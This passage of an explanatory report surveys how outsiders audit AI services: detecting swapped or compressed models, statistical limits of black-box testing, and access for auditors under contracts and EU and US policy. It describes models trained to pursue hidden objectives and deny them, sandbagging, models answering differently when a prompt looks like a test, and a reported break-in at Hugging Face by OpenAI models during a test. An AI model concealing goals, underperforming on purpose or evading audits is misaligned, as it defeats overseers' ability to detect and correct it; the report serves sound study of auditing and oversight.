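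$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a P(a) \log_2 \frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_a Q(a) \log_2 \frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always says "heads" and another says it half the time, the divergence is 0.31. Averaging over all 40 combinations gives the distance between two models.

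The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models. An auditor accepts a claimed identity if the distance is below a threshold. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With only eight combinations, or about 120 requests, the error rate was 10.6%. Collecting all the data cost $34.44, or 21 cents per model.

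This error rate is too high for a single test to prove that a service has swapped models. If 50 of 1,000 services had swapped models, the full test would correctly flag about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 of the others.

The answers also contain clues about a model's ancestry. Bruckner guessed each model's family from its nearest neighbour and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from the open-weight Qwen3 235B, about as close as two halves of one model's answers are to each other. This suggests a close relationship but doesn't prove that Writer runs Qwen. Further training can hide a model's origin. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models derives from Llama 3.3, yet it was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

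The method requires a direct answer, so Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning customers can't switch off. GPT-6 Astra would be among them.

### Maps of models and shared mistakes

Sometimes the outsider wants to know a property of a model, such as whether its training data included a certain subject. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, do this by drawing a map of models. They send the same $m$ queries to every model, embed the answers, and calculate the distance between models $f$ and $f'$ as

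$$d(f, f') = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m} \sum_{q} d_q(f, f')^2}$$

where $d_q$ measures how far apart the two models' answers to query $q$ are. If two models differ by 0.6 on one query and 0.8 on another, the distance between them is about 0.71. A standard technique called multidimensional scaling then places each model at a point so that the distances on the map match these as closely as possible. A classifier trained on the points of models with a known property predicts it for a new one.

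In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of a small Qwen model, half of them on data that included questions about politics and government. Queries about politics separated the two groups much better than queries about other subjects, though the other queries also did better than chance.

Choosing informative queries therefore greatly reduces the number needed. In the simplest case, the groups differ in only one respect and a random query has probability $\rho$ of revealing nothing about it, so all $m$ queries reveal nothing with probability $\rho^m$. Reducing this to about one in a thousand takes ten queries when $\rho = 0.5$ and 66 when $\rho = 0.9$. The paper proves a more general bound of this kind, with an extra term that shrinks as the number of labelled models grows. It also uses the labelled models' answers to estimate which queries are informative, so the outsider doesn't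 have to know in advance.

Shared mistakes can also reveal that two models have a common ancestor. Two unrelated models may both give the correct founding year of a small town because they were trained on the same web page, but they are much less likely to give the same wrong year. If wrong guesses were spread evenly between 1500 and 2025, two models would agree about once in 500 times. Real guesses cluster around plausible dates, which makes chance agreement more common, so an investigator has to measure how often unrelated models give the same wrong answer.

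Li combines the rate at which two models give the same wrong answers with the overlap in the rare facts they know. According to the paper, this distinguishes models that share weights, models further trained from a common ancestor, and models retrained from scratch. A shared mistake is weaker evidence of common weights if one model may have learned from the other's answers, since distillation can also pass on mistakes.

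### Model equality testing

A service can resemble the right model and still run an altered version of it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the search for such alterations as a two-sample test, a standard problem in statistics. The auditor collects answers from a trusted reference, such as downloaded weights, and from the service, using the same prompts and settings. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ is the same for the service, the null hypothesis is

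$$H_0: \quad P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every answer and every prompt in the test}$$

There are far too many possible answers to estimate each one's probability. Gao and colleagues instead measure how similar the answers are to one another. Their kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two answers, counts the positions at which both have the same token:

$$k(y, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = z_i\}$$

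where $L$ is the maximum length. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each source with similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the reference, $z$ and $z'$ are two from the service, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws.

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour. The reference answers "dark blue" half the time and "light blue" half the time, while the service always answers "dark blue". Two reference answers share both words half the time and one word otherwise, for an average of 1.5 shared words. Two service answers always share both words, and a reference answer and a service answer share 1.5 on average. The MMD is $1.5 + 2 - 2 \times 1.5 = 0.5$.

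An auditor has only samples of a model's answers, and two samples from the same model differ a little. The auditor can use a permutation test to estimate how much difference to expect by chance. The auditor pools the two samples, splits the pool at random into two groups many times, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as large as the one between the original samples.

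In the colour example, suppose each source gives four answers, and the only two "light blue" answers come from the reference. Of the 70 ways to split the eight answers into two groups of four, 30 put both "light blue" answers in the same group, so the p-value is 0.43. If each source gives ten answers and the reference gives all five "light blue" ones, the p-value falls to 0.03. An auditor who has the reference weights can also repeatedly draw both samples from the reference to find how much two samples from the same model normally differ.

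This kernel can miss some differences because it compares each position separately. If the reference outputs "dark blue" or "light green" with equal probability, and the service outputs "dark green" or "light blue" with equal probability, the MMD is 0. Other kernels can detect every difference, but Gao and colleagues found that they need more samples.

The team tested the method on continuations, up to 50 tokens long, of 25 short Wikipedia extracts. With an average of ten answers per prompt, its median power was 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included quantization and watermarking. In a separate experiment, the method could often detect fine-tuning on computer code, even with test prompts unrelated to code.

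### What the audit of Llama services found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the commonly used 16-bit version. By this standard, they flagged 11 of the 31. Each test cost less than a dollar.

All of Perplexity's services failed on every set of prompts, and several of Amazon's failed on some. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded Together.

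A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. However, they looked like less varied versions of Llama's answers, which could also happen if the service used a lower temperature than the customer requested.

### One request per prompt

Asking the same question ten times may alert a dishonest provider. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the service only once and do the repetition on their own copy of the model:

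1. Take 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations, get one answer to each from the service, and generate 100 answers to each locally.
2. Score every answer by how surprising its tokens are to the local model. The likeliest token at a position has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks.
3. For each prompt, find the share of local answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
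4. Check whether these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the $n$ shares in increasing order as $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(n)}$, it is

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n} \right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Four shares of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 and give a test statistic of 0.02. Shares of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61 because the service's answers are consistently more surprising than the local model's.

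Zhu and colleagues compared this test with model equality testing, allowing each 100 requests to the service. They varied the share of requests answered by a compressed version from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1.

| Compressed model | Rank-based test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
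| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank-based test did better on the 4-bit versions, but neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit ones. Both tests were much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The rank-based test requires the reference model's weights, so nobody outside the provider can use it on a closed model.

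### Compressed versions that text-based tests miss

Cai and colleagues got similar results when they trained text classifiers to distinguish four open-weight models from their 8-bit compressed versions. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing, although the same kind of classifier can tell different models apart about 98% of the time.

Model equality testing also did badly in their experiments, with power below 20% against the 8-bit versions of smaller models. The median of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues report also covers watermarking and 4-bit compression, which probably explains part of the gap. For larger models, the test worked better when the 8-bit version answered every request. When the 8-bit version answered only a fifth of them, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags honest services.

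Benchmarks were little help either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A customer may not mind a compressed model that does their task equally well, but the swap matters more to a researcher who reports results under the original model's name.

### Resellers

Some resellers offer access to closed models where the official service is expensive or unavailable, but do not document where the answers come from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such resellers in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers between September and December 2025.

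LLMmap matched 11 of these 24 services to a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but were unusually far from its signature. The table shows some of the results, with each official service's distance from its own signature for comparison.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Distance to match | Official service's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4 | 20.0 |
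| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 18.0 | 14.6 |

The evidence is strongest for GPT-4o mini, where the match was close and the reseller's version also did much worse on competition mathematics. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 matched GLM-4, but only distantly, and their accuracy on the same mathematics test fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. A model with GLM-4's 9 billion parameters would probably have done far worse, so these resellers may have used a model missing from LLMmap's library. GPT-5 mini matched a more expensive model, which a reseller trying to save money would have no reason to use.

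Zhang and colleagues also tested both methods on six services they set up themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, while model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. All six services ran models from LLMmap's library, so these rates don't show how often LLMmap misidentifies a model outside it.

The right model can also perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% on Google's own service. The team suspects the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A reseller's prices didn't predict how well its models performed. The team recommends testing performance as well as identity, and repeating the checks throughout a study because a reseller can change models at any time.

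### Tracking one service over time

Log-probabilities make it much cheaper to notice a change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x" once an hour, ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates. They then compare each token's average log-probability in one period with its average in the next:

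$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$. If one token's average moves from −0.10 to −0.14 and another's from −2.40 to −2.10, $S$ is 0.17. When a token drops off the list, the method uses the lowest log-probability in that reply, since the missing one can't be higher. A permutation test like the one for the MMD shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

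This works because most changes to a model alter nearly all its weights, which shifts the probabilities even for a meaningless prompt. The team made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models and compared three ways of detecting them. Each score in the table is the probability that the method finds a larger difference for an altered model than for an unaltered one; guessing would score 0.5.

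| Method | Score | Cost of hourly sampling for a year, at GPT-4.1's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Tracking could detect some changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. It was less sensitive to LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights far less in the same number of steps.

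The team monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the 19 OpenAI services they tracked appeared to change. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, or whether they involved the model or only the software around it.

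The main limitation is access to log-probabilities. In 2025, 23% of the working services on OpenRouter returned them, and some of the newest models from OpenAI and Google don't. The model's output subspace can indicate what kind of change has occurred, but measuring it takes many more log-probabilities. A customer who receives only text can save today's answers and use model equality testing to compare them with later ones. Short answers to Bruckner's questions would be cheaper to collect, but Bruckner hasn't measured how much they drift over several months.

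### False alarms

An honest provider's answers can differ from the reference for harmless reasons, such as different chips or a change in how many requests the server processes together. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random sampling switched off, and none of the answers exactly matched those of the same model running locally.

Bruckner found a median distance of 0.23 between the answers of two providers serving the same model, compared with 0.14 within a single deployment. Ten of 34 such provider pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner describes these ten as further apart than two distinct models typically are, but being further apart than the closest 5% does not show that. GPT-4 on Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.39 apart, which is less than the median for different models.

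Trivial formatting differences can also cause a test to flag a model. Model equality testing flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

Constant monitoring adds another source of false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues collected 1.7 million replies, and running a test with a 1% false-alarm rate on each would have produced about 17,000 false alarms. They therefore reported a change only when $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule must have missed many small changes that the method could detect in the laboratory.

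### Providers that recognise the test

A dishonest provider can send suspected test queries to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. LLMmap's questions are public and unusual, so a provider could easily look for them, although LLMmap's classifier still works after some rewording. A customer who sends the letter "x" every hour is even easier to spot. The provider could store the old log-probabilities for that prompt and keep returning them after changing the model.

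Ordinary-looking prompts make this harder. The rank-based test can use the kind of requests real customers send, and an auditor could even use answers the service has already given in real use. But Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against a provider who knows the method. Such a provider might answer with the genuine model whenever the cheaper one was likely to produce unusual scores.

Bruckner argues that a provider who could match a model's answers to any everyday question would practically be running that model. This seems too optimistic for one-word answers, because fine-tuning a small model to favour 47 and a few other choices would be much easier than reproducing the larger model's abilities. Bruckner also hasn't yet tested reworded versions of the questions.

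A provider can also use the cheaper model for only a small random share of requests. This saves less money, but the auditor needs many more samples to detect the substitution.

### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

Stronger evidence requires the provider's help. Some recent chips include a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights loaded there, which is a short code that changes if any part of them does, and signs it with a built-in key. A customer can then compare the signed hash with the one for the promised model.

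Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a server running Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, the server produced 943 tokens per second with protection and 971 without, a loss of about 3%. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, the server slowed by 15%, but commercial servers rarely handle one request at a time.

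With attestation, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The customer also needs a correct hash to compare with, which is easy to calculate for an open-weight model served with open-source software, but which only the developer can supply for a closed model. The developer's hash would still let customers confirm that a reseller was running the developer's weights, or that the weights hadn't changed since last month, without revealing anything else about them.

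Zero-knowledge proofs can show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing the weights, and they don't need special hardware, but they are still too slow for everyday use. Chauvin and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that takes several minutes to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. TOPLOC, from 2025, needs much less computation because it replaces the full proof with a form of hashing that gives similar results for similar inputs.

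All these methods need the provider's cooperation, so they suit honest providers who want to prove what they run. A reseller that secretly swaps models has no reason to use them unless customers refuse to buy without proof.

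## What a black-box audit can establish

A customer who has confirmed that a service runs the promised model still doesn't know how that model behaves. An auditor with ordinary access can only send queries and count failures, so the audit's conclusions can't be more certain than sampling statistics allow.

### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 queries at random from the kind of requests a medical chatbot receives, and none of the answers contains dangerous advice. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice on a share $p$ of such requests, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent queries would be

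$$(1 - p)^n$$

If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, the chance that it answers 3,000 independently sampled prompts without a failure is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely, so an auditor who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after $n$ clean answers is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such limits back to 1934, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 warning by Hanley and Lippman-Hand that seeing no harmful events doesn't mean the risk is zero.

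A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails no more than once in a million uses takes about three million answers without a mistake. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran evaluations of a million school mathematics problems at a time. Where a model made no mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate was 5.3 in a million, at a stricter confidence level than 95%. On one type of problem, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b had an estimated failure rate of 0.0254%. An audit of 3,000 such problems would have found no mistakes nearly half the time.

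The calculation assumes that the queries are independent. If the auditor asks 30 questions 100 times each, the sample contains only 30 questions, and a clean result shows only that the chatbot reliably fails on fewer than about 10% of questions of that kind. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If an automated judge misses a fifth of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 apparently clean answers rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

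Selective reporting can make a clean result worthless. If a model's true failure rate is 0.1%, about one in 20 batches of 3,000 queries will show no failures by chance. Someone who runs 14 such batches has about an even chance of getting at least one clean batch to publish.

### Failures outside the sample

The 0.1% limit applies only to queries drawn the way the auditor drew them. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice whenever a patient writes in Welsh, and one request in 10,000 is in Welsh. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 26% chance of including any in Welsh. The overall failure rate of 0.01% is well below the auditor's limit, but a clinic with only Welsh-speaking patients would get dangerous advice every time. The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for inputs that cause failures.

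*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that an auditor who can only query a model cannot reliably estimate the risk from hidden behaviour that is triggered rarely in testing but often in use. A model may also answer differently when a prompt looks like a test, and a provider may treat a known auditor differently from other customers.

Finding a failure is much firmer evidence than finding none. One dangerous answer proves that the service can give dangerous answers, however the auditor chose the question. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, since one failure in 3,000 random queries is consistent with anything from about 8 to 1,900 failures in a million. The auditor should record the exact request, the settings and the time, because the same request may get a different answer later, by chance or because the provider has changed the model.

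### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

A developer can often fix a failure after seeing it, so the greater worry before a release is failures that testing hasn't revealed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session will contain a new kind of failure.

The classic Good–Turing estimator gives the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 2,000 sessions with a coding agent reveal nine kinds of failure, four of them only once, the estimated probability of a new kind of failure in the next session is 4 in 2,000, or 0.2%. But a developer who recalculates this after every session and stops when the estimate looks low enough will tend to stop when it is too low by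 chance.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the probability of a new kind of failure is at least $u$. After each session, the gambler's money changes by the factor

$$1 + \lambda (u - X)$$

where $X$ is 1 if the session contained a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. So if the gambler does reach $20, the developer can reject the claim with 95% confidence, no matter when it happens or how often anyone checked.

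With $u = 0.1\%$ and $\lambda = 1$, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.001, so reaching $20 takes about 3,000 such sessions in a row, the same number the rule of three gives. A single new failure would leave the gambler with a thousandth of the money. Smaller bets grow the money more slowly but leave more of it after a failure, so the method averages over all bet sizes. It also averages over games that start at different sessions, because the probability of a new kind of failure falls as testing continues.

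This method gave tighter limits than two versions of the Good–Turing method on records of real coding sessions. Its guarantee still requires that the test sessions resemble real use, or that the developer knows how they differ and can correct for it. An outside auditor usually doesn't know what customers ask, so the developer is in a much better position to use this method.

### The case for deeper access

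Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to see more than outputs. A model accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the results. With only outputs, they can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning.

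Auditors who have the weights can calculate gradients, which makes the search for harmful inputs much more efficient. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues consider what they call outside-the-box access equally important, meaning access to documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Knowing what went into the training data helps an auditor decide what to look for.

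The usual objection to giving auditors deeper access is that it could expose trade secrets. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses on a model without being able to copy it, having them work in secure rooms, and legally binding them to confidentiality. Black-box access also protects secrets less well than companies might hope, since outsiders have used it to recover an output matrix, hidden prompts and training data.

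In 2021, Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for querying. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves in practice. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests.

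The practical argument for black-box testing is strong because a deployed product includes a system prompt, filters and often a search tool, and an auditor who examined only the weights would miss all of them. Testing the product is also cheap, since the audits of Llama services cost less than a dollar each. But Casper and colleagues don't propose giving up queries, so most of these arguments support including black-box testing in every audit without settling whether it is enough.

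### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training. They then asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to find it. Three of them did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the team limited to an API failed.

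This supports Casper and colleagues, but one failure by one team is weak evidence. The API team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. If the data did, a provider could help auditors a great deal without giving them access to the weights.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game hundreds of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained each model, in one of two ways, not to admit the behaviour.

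The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every run, it could chat with the model and write the model's system prompt. After generating 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type of access | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
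| Text completion: the model continues raw text, with no chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: the auditor alters the activations to make the model more honest | Internal | 22.3% |

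For the three most successful tools, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. Without the second model, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, and the agent often didn't use them. For example, it didn't use text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Internal tools helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% where the hidden behaviour came from documents and the training against confession was weaker. In these models, ordinary chat revealed one of the 14 behaviours, scepticism towards AI regulation when discussing specific laws, in one run of 16. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts raised this to 8, but prefilling with a second model's prompts raised it to 15. No internal tool helped to find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, while user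 sampling found it in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

An ordinary customer can't use all of the successful black-box tools, so these results contradict Casper and colleagues less than they first appear to. Text completion and user sampling require control over the format in which text reaches the model, so they don't work on a chat service that adds its own formatting to every request. If the service doesn't allow prefilling either, a customer would be closer to the 35.5% in the first row. Providers could give auditors these tools without revealing any weights, which seems an easy improvement.

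The internal tools' poor results may also be due more to the agent than to the access. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. Haiku 4.5 is far from the best model now available, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence.

No tool worked well on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from examples and had received the stronger training against confessing it. The average success rate was 22.2%, and the best tool beat ordinary chat by only 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles real hidden behaviour, so the overall averages shouldn't be taken as the odds of success in a real audit.

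All 56 models were concealing something, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that wasn't. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), only some of the models hid their abilities. Testers classified one of five models correctly using prompts and internal probes, and two once they could train the models.

### Which questions need internal access

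Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to act as auditors and measured how much the networks gained from deeper access, more queries and more computing power on three tasks.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left| \, \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{group 1}] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{group 2}] \, \right|$$

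Internal access adds little when an auditor measures a gap in approval rates between groups, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. Suppose a lender's model approves 62% of 500 test applications from men and 55% of 500 from women. The gap is 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. The auditor can reduce that margin to about 2 points by testing 5,000 applications from each group, without access to the weights.

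The second task was to detect a developer who secretly returned the model's answer to a different input. The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. An auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries were allowed. Giving the auditor the classifier's raw score and all its internal layers as well raised the average to roughly 0.7, which is still unreliable.

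The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The detectors learned from examples in which the researchers knew whether the model was lying.

| What the detector saw | Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The reply, without internal activations | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| The reply and the layer closest to the output | 100 | 0.92 |
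| The reply and the layer closest to the output | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Access to a single internal layer therefore raised scores slightly more than 2,900 additional examples did, and deeper layers added almost nothing. But these scores are for the kind of lie the detectors were trained on. On new kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chose an answer it wouldn't normally give, detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing.

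Together, the experiments suggest that an auditor's access should depend on what the audit is trying to find out. Queries are enough to measure how often a service does something on a defined set of inputs, if the auditor can afford enough of them. They are a poor way to find out whether a developer is faking the answers. For hidden behaviour, the evidence supports giving auditors training data and flexible control over prompts at least as strongly as it supports giving them access to activations.

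### Contracts and trade secrets

Outsiders also need permission to test, or at least some confidence that testing won't get them into trouble. As of 2025, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from trying to discover the underlying components of its models and from using their outputs to develop competing ones. Anthropic's commercial terms similarly banned reverse engineering and training competing models.

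Counting harmful answers probably isn't reverse engineering, but recovering a model's width or output matrix clearly could be. A researcher who relies on a provider's permission may also have to accept the provider's limits on publication, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI.

Trade-secret law is less restrictive than these contracts. In the United States and the European Union, it generally allows people to study a product they obtained lawfully, though a contract can limit this. Weights, training data and internal test results are easier to protect as trade secrets than a model's ordinary answers, and companies cite confidentiality when they resist auditors' requests for access to this material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to an API.

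For most researchers, losing an account is a more immediate risk than a lawsuit. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the federal computer-misuse law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account, and it suits research into security flaws better than research into bias or false statements. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and protect those people's accounts from suspension.

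The European Union's 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives independent evaluators some protection. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who meet certain conditions. The promise helps evaluators whom a company has accepted, but may not cover a researcher who starts testing without asking.

### The European Commission's powers

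Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if it can't tell from a provider's documents whether the provider is complying with the law, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can request access through an API or by further technical means, including the source code, so it isn't limited to what a customer can see.

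Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could also recall a model in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

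The Commission's powers far exceed its capacity to use them. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission also depends on hearing about problems in time. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

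The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office requested information, which the Commission can demand under Article 91, but did not request access to a model.

### Outside auditors in the United States

American companies have mostly decided for themselves what outsiders may examine. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, so in that respect they had less access than a paying customer usually has. The incident fell outside California's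 reporting law, which covers only narrowly defined safety incidents.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

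The AI labs' promise to hire auditors is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. The commitments, as reported, don't specify what access the auditors will get. An auditor with only API access could satisfy them but would have trouble detecting many of the problems that worry Casper and colleagues. Each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to press too hard for more access.

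### Laws against copying and their effect on audits

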